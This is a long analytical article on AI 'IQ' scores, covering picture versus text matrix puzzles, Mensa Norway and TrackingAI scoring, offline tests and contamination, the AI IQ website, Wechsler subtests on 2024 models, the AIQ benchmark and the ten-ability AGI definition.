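GPT-5 is unusual, though, because adding text to the picture rarely closed the gap. On the easy version, with eight boxes and one token, it raised o4-mini's score only from 0.042 to 0.055. Grok 4.1 Fast had a perfect score in text but 0.014 with pictures, and about 51 of its 64 guesses named boxes that didn't exist. The answer format may explain part of this, since the text version numbers the boxes while the picture versions use positions on a grid. But the format wasn't what held GPT-5 back, since it did well with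 the picture and text together.

In the card-sorting test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes after five right answers in a row. Models again did better in text, but more of them reached the human range than on the other tests, perhaps because a card has only a few large features to read.

### Misreading the picture or missing the rule

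Haznitrama and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that models wrote out for the matrix puzzles. Some models described visual features or patterns that weren't there, an example of the poor vision that Lott noticed in 2024. Others chose a complicated rule instead of a simple one. In one picture puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that all nine positions in a cell were full and concluded that the cells in a row combined to fill the whole grid. The real rule was simpler, and GPT-5 chose the wrong answer.

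Models still make some mistakes when the questions are given as text. One answer had to contain five lower-case vowels and four capital letters, but GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has only four lower-case vowels.

The researchers then gave the models hints about the kinds of pattern to look for. On average, the hints made no significant difference in either format. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are weak at abstract reasoning, not at knowing which patterns to consider. For the picture puzzles, I think misreading the images explains the result just as well. If a model counts four triangles in a cell that has five, telling it to look for a change in number won't help much.

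Generally stronger models were also not reliably better with pictures. Across the ten models, accuracy on the picture matrices had almost no correlation with the average score on 11 standard AI tests (r = 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). This is a rough estimate because it covers only ten models, but it is consistent with Claude 4.6 Opus scoring 130 in words and 82 with pictures.

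The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Each model took the matrix puzzles only once, and the human participants were aged 18 to 31. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast did the matrices with reasoning switched off, because they had been using up their output limit before answering. Picture results could also vary a lot between runs. On the easy search task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

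Gemini 3 Pro solved only 40 per cent of the picture matrices, yet its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 132 on Mensa Norway's pictures in April 2026. The newer model may simply be better, but the puzzles and image layouts also differ, and Mensa Norway's questions are public. A high score on those 35 picture puzzles may therefore not carry over to other matrix tests.

A test that mixes formats can hide a model's weakness on picture questions. The 1996 IQ test that Abdelkarim and colleagues used has 14 kinds of question. According to PsyPost, they include synonyms, analogies, arithmetic, number sequences, mental rotation of shapes and picture matrices. A model could fail all the picture questions and still get a respectable total from the words and numbers, so testers should report the visual score separately.

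A tester can find out fairly easily why a model fails a picture puzzle by asking it to describe the picture before solving it and having a person check the description. If the description is wrong, the model has misread the picture. If the description is right but the answer is wrong, the model has probably missed the rule. The tester can then give the model a correct description and see whether the answer changes. To compare the model's scores on the descriptions with human scores, the tester would also have to give the same descriptions to people who haven't seen the pictures.

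## Turning answers into an IQ score, and checking that it can be trusted

The web page for Mensa Norway's test doesn't show the table that turns right answers into an IQ. Visitors submit their answers and get back only an IQ, so outsiders know a few points on the scale and have to work out the rest. Mensa International credits one person, Olav Hoel Dørum, with both the questions and the scoring.

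### From right answers to a number

Lott chose 3 points an answer for his extension of the scale below 85 because Mensa Norway's own scores rise by that much just above it. For fewer than 13 right answers, this gives:

IQ = 85 − 3 × (13 − right answers)

Random guessing gets about 5.8 answers right on average (35 ÷ 6), which gives his baseline of 63.5. So a model that scores in the low sixties has shown no ability to solve the puzzles. Voronoi (2025) listed GPT-4o at 63 and Grok-3 Think at 60 on the picture version in June 2025, so neither did better than random guessing.

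Guessing also adds to higher scores. If a model solves some puzzles and guesses the rest, a rough estimate of the number it really solved is:

solved = (right answers − 35 ÷ 6) × 6 ÷ 5

For GPT-4's 13 right answers in 2024, this gives an estimate of 8.6 puzzles solved. The other four or so were probably lucky guesses. Mensa Norway encourages people to guess too, so the norms presumably include some luck and the IQ itself doesn't need correcting. But the estimate suggests that a model can get an IQ of 85 on this test by solving about a quarter of the puzzles and guessing the rest.

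Every puzzle earns one point, although the puzzles get harder as the test goes on. A person who gets 20 right has usually solved most of the early puzzles and missed more of the later ones. Models don't always follow this pattern. In *IQ Tests Results for AI* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of TrackingAI, one reader pointed out that some leading models struggled with early puzzles that most people find easy. A model that misses five easy puzzles and solves five hard ones gets the same IQ as a person who does the reverse, but the model's IQ is a worse guide to whether it will solve the next puzzle.

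### Scores above the maximum

At least two reported scores exceed Mensa Norway's maximum of 145. Analytics Vidhya listed 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and in April 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for a newer model.

The most likely explanation is that Lott extended the scale upwards, as he had already done downwards. If each correct answer above 13 is also worth 3 points, a test-taker reaches 145 with 33 right, and the last two answers raise the score to 148 and 151. The reported scores of 150 and 147 both fit just under that limit. As averages over seven runs, they would mean missing about two and nine questions out of 245, respectively. No published source confirms this, and the step may well be smaller near the top. But if 145 takes all 35 correct answers, each one above 13 is worth only 2.7 points on average, and a score of 150 would be impossible.

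By May 2026 the extra points no longer appeared in the reported scores. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), which took its figures from a ranking of TrackingAI's results, listed GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 Expert Mode both at exactly 145. That is the official maximum, which suggests that either TrackingAI or whoever compiled the ranking capped the scores.

Based on the score of 150, CryptoSlate claimed that GPT-5.4 Pro had beaten 99.96 per cent of all people. That percentage is correct for an IQ of 150 on a bell curve, where about one person in 2,300 scores higher. But Mensa Norway never gives anyone a 150, so its norms can't support the claim. Scores that high are imprecise even on tests that do give them. According to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, the difference between 145 and 150 may come down to one or two questions. It is safest to read both 147 and 150 as "at or near the maximum",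 without ranking one above the other.

### How much a score moves by chance

Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of the 35 puzzles, and the result on one puzzle doesn't affect the next. It gets 28 right on average, but its total varies from sitting to sitting with a standard deviation of:

√(35 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.4 answers

At 3 points per answer, that is about 7 IQ points. If two equally good models each took the test once, their scores would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time.

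Averaging seven runs, as TrackingAI does, reduces the 7-point variation to about 2.7 points. Real models' scores probably vary by less than 7 points from run to run, because models tend to get the same puzzles right each time. A model that always solves 24 of the puzzles, always fails 3 and has an even chance on each of the other 8 would also average 28 correct, but its IQ score would vary by only about 4 points.

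More runs can't remove the luck of which puzzles the test contains. A different set of 35, just as hard for people, might include six of the kind that this model always fails. Seven runs on the same questions will give similar scores, but that agreement doesn't show how the model would do on other puzzles. The average can therefore measure precisely how a model does on Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles, but only roughly how well it solves matrix puzzles in general.

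With the questions given in words, o3's reported scores varied about as much as one would expect, from 136 in April 2025 to 135 on 5 June and 133 about a week later. The drop in OpenAI's o1 Pro's score is harder to explain. CryptoSlate reported its score in words as 122 in April 2025, but it was 102 in the list that Mr Branding reposted in June. That 20-point drop is equivalent to nearly seven answers, more than four times the typical chance difference between two seven-run averages. OpenAI may have changed the model, TrackingAI may have changed the prompt, or some answers may have gone missing.

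### TrackingAI's retry rule and a score of 73

TrackingAI asks a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, so blank answers should be very rare. Even a model that refused half the time at random would refuse ten times in a row on only about one question in a thousand. Many blanks therefore suggest a fault in the connection, the prompt or the program that extracts the answer.

This matters for GPT-5.4 Pro's odd score of 73 in words, which Ekonomim listed in the same month that CryptoSlate reported 150.

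The two reports may not contradict each other. CryptoSlate doesn't specify whether the 150 was for words or pictures. If it was for pictures, it could be the same near-perfect result that others listed as 145 after the official maximum was applied, and the text version may never have scored 150.

One bad run still wouldn't explain the 73. Suppose the text version had been averaging 150. A run with no right answers scores 46 on Lott's scale, so more than five of the seven runs would have had to fail that way to bring the average down to 73. If the failed runs produced random letters instead, more than six would have had to fail. Guessing in all seven runs doesn't fit either, since that would give an average close to 63.5.

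Most questions may have gone unanswered in every run. A model that solves nearly every puzzle it answers would score 73 if only nine or ten of its 35 answers reached the scoring program. OpenAI's Pro models reason for a long time, so their replies might time out or get cut off before the final letter. The other two models with puzzling scores when tested in words, o1 Pro and GPT 5.5 Pro, are also Pro models, which may be relevant. But GPT-5.4 Pro completed the picture version without trouble, which counts against a simple time limit. TrackingAI doesn't seem to have published a cause. Anyone with the answer log could quickly check for missing answers by counting the blanks. Until someone does, the 73 is best left out of comparisons.

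### How TrackingAI made its offline test

A model could also get a high score because the answers were in its training data. Mensa Norway's puzzles have been online for years, and people discuss the solutions. TrackingAI's site adds to the problem by showing a puzzle with a description in words and the models' reasoning, so a newer model could have learned the test from text as well as pictures.

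The offline test is meant to check for this. CryptoSlate describes it as 100 pattern-recognition questions, and a longer test also gives less noisy scores. If a model gets 80 per cent of questions right on average, its score varies by about 4 percentage points on 100 questions, compared with almost 7 on 35.

It is much less clear how the results were converted into IQ scores. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes the test as designed to be as difficult as Mensa Norway's, but CryptoSlate's article on GPT-5.4 Pro calls it harder. Neither mentions a comparison group of people, and no public document seems to describe one.

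The only evidence of human results is a remark by Lott that a commenter quoted in the Hacker News thread. After giving o3's offline score of 116, Lott said the median reader of his newsletter, Maximum Truth, had scored 104. So some people have taken a version of the test, but readers who volunteer for an IQ quiz aren't a representative sample of the public.

The direction of the error depends on who Lott's readers were. RIOT IQ's *Why a Norm Sample Matters for IQ Test Accuracy* (2026), from a company that sells an IQ test, explains that a comparison group of curious university students makes everyone else's scores too low, while a group recruited through social media makes them too high because many of its members aren't trying. Lott's readers could have resembled either group. If their true median IQ were 115, for example, a test that gave them a median of 104 would score people 11 points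 too low, and o3's 116 should have been about 127. That correction would remove more than half of the 20-point gap between o3's scores on this test and the public one.

### Why public and offline scores differ

CryptoSlate's figures from April 2025 include five pairs of scores, in which the same model took both tests.

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
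| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, as pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |

Memorised answers, badly matched norms, or questions that are harder for models than for people could each produce a gap, though news reports often treat it as a measure of memorised answers.

Norms alone can't explain the scores in this table. If the only problem were that offline scores ran too low, models with the same offline score should have similar public scores. But Llama 4 Maverick and the picture version of o1 Pro both scored 97 offline and were 20 points apart on the public test. The difference in format may account for much of that gap, since o1 Pro had to read the images. The pictures in the offline test may also be easier to make out, which would explain why o1 Pro did better on that test than on Mensa Norway's.

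Harder questions wouldn't matter if the norms were good, because people would also get fewer right and each correct answer would be worth more IQ points. Difficulty causes a gap only when the norms fail to correct for it, or when the questions are hard for models in a way that they aren't for people. The second would happen if models were given descriptions that made one puzzle easy and another almost impossible, while people saw the pictures.

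Memorised answers are the most natural explanation for the gap between GPT-4o's two scores. Its 95 on the public test corresponds to about 16 right answers, while its 64 on the offline test is close to the guessing level on Lott's scale. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) puts the bottom of the range of offline scores at about 60. If the two tests are equally hard, a model that can solve a third or more of one shouldn't have to guess on the other. But the assumption that they are equally hard depends on TechRadar's description, and a harder offline test would leave a weak model guessing even if it had never seen a Mensa puzzle.

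Jaš compared the two sets of scores between May 2024 and September 2025 and noticed that older models kept up with newer ones better on the public test than on the offline test. Jaš suggests contamination as a possible reason, and also points to the steeper rise in public scores. Neither pattern is strong evidence of contamination. The public puzzles are at least as likely to be in newer models' training data, so contamination should have helped those models too, and scores on two tests with different scales can rise at different rates without any memorising.

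There are few later pairs of public and offline scores. According to Jaš, the best scores in September 2025 were about 140 on the public test and 125 offline, a gap of 15 points, though they may not belong to the same model. GPT 5.5 Pro's 2026 scores, 73 public and 130 offline, can't be used because the public score is doubtful. The maximum score of 145 will also shrink the gap as offline scores rise. GPT-5.6 scored 136 offline in July 2026, so its gap can't be more than 9 points on the official scale, however many answers it has memorised.

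A tester could separate the causes by making a new version of each of the 35 public puzzles, with the same rule but different shapes and the right answer under a different letter. A model that solves the puzzles should do equally well on both versions. If it gets 30 originals right but only 24 of the new ones, memorised answers probably add about six questions, or 18 IQ points, to its score. A group of people would then take the new versions and the offline test. If they also scored lower offline, the problem would be the norms. If only the models did, the offline questions must be harder for models than for people. This would take a few days of drawing and perhaps a hundred volunteers, which is a small effort given how often people quote these scores.

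One commenter in the Hacker News thread also looked for signs of memorising in the models' written reasoning for a featured puzzle. The models seemed to have the rule from the start. None tried several interpretations, and none worked down the columns, which would also have led to the answer. This could be a sign of contamination, but a strong solver also sees an easy rule at once, and a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what led to the answer. The same check would be more informative on a hard offline puzzle, because a model that immediately named an unusual rule there couldn't have read the solution on the internet.

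Keeping the questions secret also has limits, because TrackingAI has to send them to a company's servers to test its model, and it has now done so many times. This would matter only if a developer stored the questions and trained on them, and there's no evidence that any has. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI accepts that its precautions don't rule out indirect exposure.

### Training on similar puzzles

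Even a secret question may be of a familiar kind. Most matrix puzzles draw on the same small set of rules, such as rotating a shape, adding another copy of it or combining two cells to make a third. A developer can write a program that generates a million puzzles from these rules and train a model on them. The model will then have had extensive practice on similar puzzles, even though the offline questions were never in its training data.

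Researchers have trained systems in this way for years. The World Economic Forum (2018) described an experiment in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote a program to generate matrix puzzles and trained several systems on them. Some tests used new puzzles that depended on the same features as the training puzzles, such as the number of shapes. Other tests used puzzles that depended on different features, and the systems did much worse on the least familiar ones. A secret test made of standard matrix rules resembles the easier tests in that experiment, since it asks new questions based on familiar rules.

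A result from December 2024 raises the same issue. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, announced that o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on questions that the organisers keep largely private, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing (statement reposted by Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year. The o3 model had trained on the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for that purpose, but Chollet still regarded the result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He may well be right, because each puzzle has its own rule and a model can't pass by learning a short list of rules. But without a score for the same model before that training, nobody can tell how much it contributed.

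People also practise for IQ tests, and Mensa Norway invites them to use its home test to prepare for the supervised one, which contains similar puzzles. Someone who has just learned that two cells can combine into a third will find the next such puzzle easier, and people generally gain a few points when they retake an IQ test. The norms already reflect a little of this practice, because some people in any comparison group have seen such puzzles before.

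*Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), by a former clinical psychologist, argues that IQ tests rely on assumptions about how much similar material test-takers have already seen, and that these assumptions fail for AI. A keen person might work through a few hundred matrix puzzles before a test, but a model can train on more than anyone could solve in a lifetime. Developers rarely disclose whether their models have done so.

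A model that has learned to solve standard matrix puzzles has a real skill, so practice alone isn't a reason to dismiss every high score. But practice does make the score a weaker guide to the model's other abilities. IQ scores interest people because someone who does well on unfamiliar puzzles tends to do well on other mental tasks. After heavy training on one kind of puzzle, a model's score could rise by 30 points while its other abilities stay the same. The best check is to take a puzzle whose rule doesn't appear in ordinary matrix tests and give it to models and to people who have had about equally little practice.

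### AI IQ, a score without an IQ test

A website that appeared in 2026 avoids matrix tests altogether. AI IQ is the work of Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain company Stacks. It assigns an estimated IQ to more than 50 models without giving any of them an IQ test. Instead, it combines results from twelve existing AI benchmarks, which VentureBeat lists in four groups:

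| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

For each benchmark, Shea drew a curve by hand that turns a percentage into an IQ. The site combines the results within each group and then takes a plain average:

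IQ = (abstract + mathematics + programming + academic) ÷ 4

For example, a hypothetical model that scored 130, 140, 125 and 133 in the four groups would get an IQ of 132. If Shea considers a benchmark easy, or thinks models may have trained on its questions, its curve flattens out early so that a high percentage can't earn a very high IQ. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and the site lowers the estimate when results are missing so that developers can't gain by leaving out their worst tests. A low IQ on the site can therefore belong to a weak model or to one that few people have tested.

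In mid-May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, at about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at about 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 129. Only 7 points separated first from fifth, so slightly different curves could have changed the order.

The most serious problem is that the method has no comparison group. An IQ of 136 normally means that about one person in 120 scores higher. FrontierMath results can't be used to work out such a ranking, because its mathematics problems are so difficult that nearly all adults would score zero. The site's 136 reflects Shea's judgement of how clever a person would have to be to match the model's results.

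Averaging the group scores would distort the IQ even if the curves were perfect, because fewer people do very well in four areas than in one. Suppose the four group scores had a correlation of 0.5 in people, an invented but plausible figure. Only about one person in 175 would then average 130 or more across the groups. A properly normed test would give someone who scored 130 in every group an IQ of about 138, but AI IQ would give them 130. Psychologists avoid this problem by looking up the combined score in a separate table.

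Most critics have objected to the use of a single number. On X, one called the exercise nonsense because AI is "far too jagged", meaning that a model can do graduate-level physics but fail at something a child finds easy. Another pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored close to the maximum on one well-known knowledge test while failing half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Digital Today reported complaints that a single score is easily misunderstood when abilities differ so much between fields. People's abilities vary as well, but they correlate strongly enough for one number to summarise them fairly well. Shea could check from his own data whether the same is true of AI models' scores on these twelve benchmarks.

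Another complaint was about transparency. Shea lists the benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but according to VentureBeat he hasn't published the underlying data or the exact formulas, so outsiders can't recalculate a score or see how much it depends on one curve. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, was milder. In *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, he found the site interesting for research but wasn't sure what people can learn from this kind of benchmarking.

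Shea doesn't appear to have answered these critics one by one, but his site presents IQ as a metaphor and acknowledges the limits of the comparison. The site also gives models a separate score for emotional intelligence. Half of that score comes from a test judged by Anthropic's Claude, so Shea corrects for bias by taking 200 points off every Anthropic model's raw rating on that test. It is good that he disclosed this, although VentureBeat gives no evidence that 200 is the right amount.

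The site has some value as a metaphor. Several people told VentureBeat's reporter or wrote on X that it matched their experience of the models, and a ranking from twelve varied benchmarks probably predicts usefulness at work better than 35 picture puzzles do. But comparing its numbers with real test scores is misleading. Three OpenAI models have received an "IQ of 136", each by a different method: o3 on Mensa Norway's puzzles in April 2025, GPT-5.5 on Shea's curves in May 2026 and GPT-5.6 on TrackingAI's offline test in July 2026. Only the Mensa Norway score comes from a published IQ test, and o3 took it with the puzzles described in words.

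## Results on a full clinical test, part by part

No AI system has a published full-scale IQ from a Wechsler test. Researchers at Google and the University of Washington came closest when they gave six models most of the adult scale and scored each part separately. Most of the models beat at least 98 per cent of people on the parts that use words and digits, but five of the six did worse than 99 per cent of people on the parts that use pictures.

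Galatzer-Levy and colleagues published the study in May 2026, but the scores first came out in October 2024, in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024), which also covers four models that couldn't accept pictures. The models in the study date from 2024 or slightly earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Six models from 2024 on the Wechsler scale

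The researchers turned each question into a prompt with the instructions and example from the examiner's manual. They cut a sentence saying that a problem could be repeated only once, because models tended to ask for the repeat instead of answering. They kept words such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear anything. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and discussed the unclear ones. They used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

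The researchers used Figure Weights in place of Block Design and left out all the processing-speed subtests, including Coding and Cancellation (marking targets on a crowded sheet). That left three of the four main scores, which are on the same scale as an IQ. The last column is a plain average, which the researchers didn't calculate.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average of the three |
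|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 113 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |

The 2024 version of the results swaps the scores of 50 and 52 for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That order fits their subtest scores better, so the later table probably contains an error, though a two-point difference hardly matters at that level.

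Each subtest is scored from 1 to 19, with 10 as the average. All six models got 19 for general knowledge and between 13 and 15 for explaining how two words are alike. All six got 1 for noticing what is missing from a picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to score above 1 on picture matrices, where its 8 put it at the 25th percentile. It got 10 for working out which shapes balance a scale.

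The high working-memory scores are the least informative, because the models had the digits in view. Even so, Gemini Nano, a small text-only model designed to run on a device instead of in a data centre, could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards. It also got the bottom mark for sorting mixed letters and numbers. So these subtests could distinguish a very weak model from a strong one in 2024, but they probably measured the ability to follow a rule, not memory.

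### What an average of 124 hides

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 124 would put a person in roughly the top 5 or 6 per cent, but about nine people in ten would beat it at perceptual reasoning. The average is even less representative for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It is 101, about the same as an ordinary adult's, but one of the model's three scores is well above average, one is close to the maximum and one is at the very bottom of the scale.

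The gap between verbal and perceptual scores was at least 64 points for every model. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that only about two in a thousand people in the comparison group had a gap that large. An examiner can reasonably guess that a person with a full-scale IQ of 124 is fairly good with both words and pictures, but the same guess would be badly wrong for these models.

The 124 isn't a full-scale IQ, which also requires a processing-speed score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over four parts would be about 105, slightly above average, if it had scored 50 for speed, and 130, in the top few per cent, if it had scored 150. Examiners also take the full-scale IQ from the publisher's table instead of averaging the main scores. And the models could reread the questions, unlike the people in the comparison group.

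The 2024 paper also concludes that the usual positive correlation between mental abilities breaks down in models when picture tasks are included. That doesn't quite follow, because abilities correlate when the test-takers who do better on one task also do better on another, which can happen even if everyone does badly on the second task. Across the six models in the table, verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.5, mostly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both. Working memory and perceptual scores don't correlate at all. With only six models, several of them scoring at the top or bottom of a scale, none of these figures is strong evidence.

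### The AIQ Benchmark

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient Benchmark (AIQ), because so many scores were at one end of the human scale. It has nine subtests and 428 questions, which software gives and scores. Despite its name, the AIQ doesn't produce an IQ. The researchers report the percentage of right answers and have no results for people.

The verbal part involves defining mostly rare words. The memory part uses strings of digits and letters, some far too long for any person to hold in mind. For the picture part, the researchers drew new matrix puzzles with more complicated rules, such as shapes that increase in a Fibonacci sequence. They also generated pictures with an image model and used Photoshop to remove something essential from each one.

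The two algebra subtests are the most useful, because they put the same kind of problem in words and in pictures. In one of the harder text questions, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to find what balances five rectangles. With four unknown weights and only three equations, it can work out only the ratios between the weights. If a heart weighs 8 units, a triangle must weigh 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, and the only option that matches is two hearts and three triangles (16 + 39).

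The researchers tested six Gemini models. This table shows the oldest, the newest and one from the middle.

| Subtest | Questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Algebra in text | 39 | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Matching a string of digits | 18 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 38.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
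| Sorting digits | 18 | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern completion (matrices) | 45 | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Each question in pattern completion and both algebra subtests has five answer options, so a model that guessed would get about 20 per cent right. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 13 of the 45 matrices right, only about four more than expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 36 right.

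The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others. They estimated that the odds of a right answer were about 52 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a question that the older model had an even chance of getting right, the newer one would have a 98 per cent chance, about twice as high. Not all of the difference comes from two years of progress, because the older model is from Google's cheaper Flash line and the newer one is from its stronger Pro line.

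The models' vocabulary scores barely differ. The researchers meant the test to get harder as the words got rarer, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right definition for almost 96 per cent of the words on the AIQ, yet it scored at the 9th percentile for vocabulary on the Wechsler scale, where people define words themselves. The word lists differ, but the simplest explanation is that recognising a definition is much easier than producing one that a psychologist would accept. A multiple-choice version of a clinical subtest may therefore make a model look better than the original would.

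### Whether the weakness with pictures will last

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the uneven scores as a sign of a limit in how the models are built. In their view, models are good at manipulating language-like symbols but lack a general ability to reason that works equally well with pictures. They suggest that more data and computing power may never fix some of the visual weaknesses. Their main evidence is that the models improved much faster at algebra in text than in pictures.

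Their own table supports this only up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each version of the algebra test has 39 questions, and these are the numbers of right answers for all six models:

| Gemini model | Right in text | Right in pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.5 Pro | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| 2.5 Flash | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| 2.5 Pro | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 3.0 Flash | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 38 | 38 | 0 |

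The gap nearly disappears with the last two models. Scores for spotting missing objects, the other main example of a visual weakness, didn't improve at all over the first three models, but then rose from 26 out of 49 to 31, 34 and 39. In their summary, the researchers describe this kind of ability as "largely stagnant", which fits the first half of the table much better than the second. They also expect future models to outgrow the whole benchmark soon, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit on these tasks.

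Part of their argument still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two lowest scores are both on picture tests, while it got at least 97 per cent on everything in text. A score of 38 out of 39 is so close to the maximum that a gap could reappear with harder pictures. Outsiders also don't know what Google changed between versions, so the improvement doesn't prove that more data and computing were enough. The researchers mention that the models' weakness with pictures may have come from seeing too few in training. Developers can correct that, and the later scores are more consistent with Google correcting it than with a fixed limit.

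The subtests have too few questions for fine comparisons. On the memory subtests, one question is worth 5.6 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80 per cent on the matrices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. Gemini 3.0 Flash, an earlier and cheaper model, got 38 matrices right against 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that difference is too small to mean anything. The table's intervals of "100 to 100" for perfect memory scores are misleading. They come from repeatedly resampling a model's own answers, so if all 18 are right, every resample is perfect. A model that was right 85 per cent of the time in the long run would still get 18 out of 18 about once in 20 attempts.

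The big changes are much larger than this noise, however. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and found a similarly uneven pattern on the picture tests.

As of October 2026, no study seems to have given Wechsler subtests to models released in 2026. Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro provide a rough link between the Wechsler subtests and the AIQ matrices because they took both in the Google study. Each had a Wechsler perceptual score of 50 and got about a third of the AIQ matrices right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80 per cent of the same matrices right, so it would very probably score well above 50 on the Wechsler scale and might well beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81. Without human results on the AIQ, nobody can work out how far above 50 it would score.

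### Ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*

Wechsler tests leave out a lot of what people can do. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposed a wider list of abilities for judging artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Publishers have revised almost all the major IQ batteries to follow this theory, at least loosely. Kevin McGrew, one of its main developers, co-wrote the paper with them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks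 and colleagues excluded six of these, mostly physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell. They also split long-term memory into two separate abilities, storing new information and retrieving existing knowledge.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent of the total, divided among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding a rule from examples (including matrix puzzles), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting when a rule changes. A grader gives the model suitable tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, uses existing benchmarks where they help, and decides how many points the model has earned.

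| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

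GPT-5 got only 4 out of 10 points for working memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, whereas GPT-4o had reached the maximum on the Wechsler working memory scale. The two tests measure different skills under that name. The Wechsler subtests use digits, letters and spoken arithmetic, which chatbots receive as text. Hendrycks and colleagues give only 2 of the 10 points for text, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got them. The rest are for remembering sounds, pictures, places and films. The pattern is similar for speed, where both models got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and nothing for the other seven skills, such as reaction time or moving a mouse pointer.

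Storing new long-term memories is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The tasks include recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel that the user shared yesterday. A model could get top marks on every Wechsler subtest and still have no lasting memory, because the hour-long session never tests what someone remembers the next day. Developers often work around the problem by putting earlier conversations back into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this won't work for weeks of accumulated experience.

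Both models also got zero for avoiding made-up answers, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions on a factual test, and that Anthropic's models gave far fewer. The zeros in this table apply to the two OpenAI models the researchers graded, not to chatbots in general.

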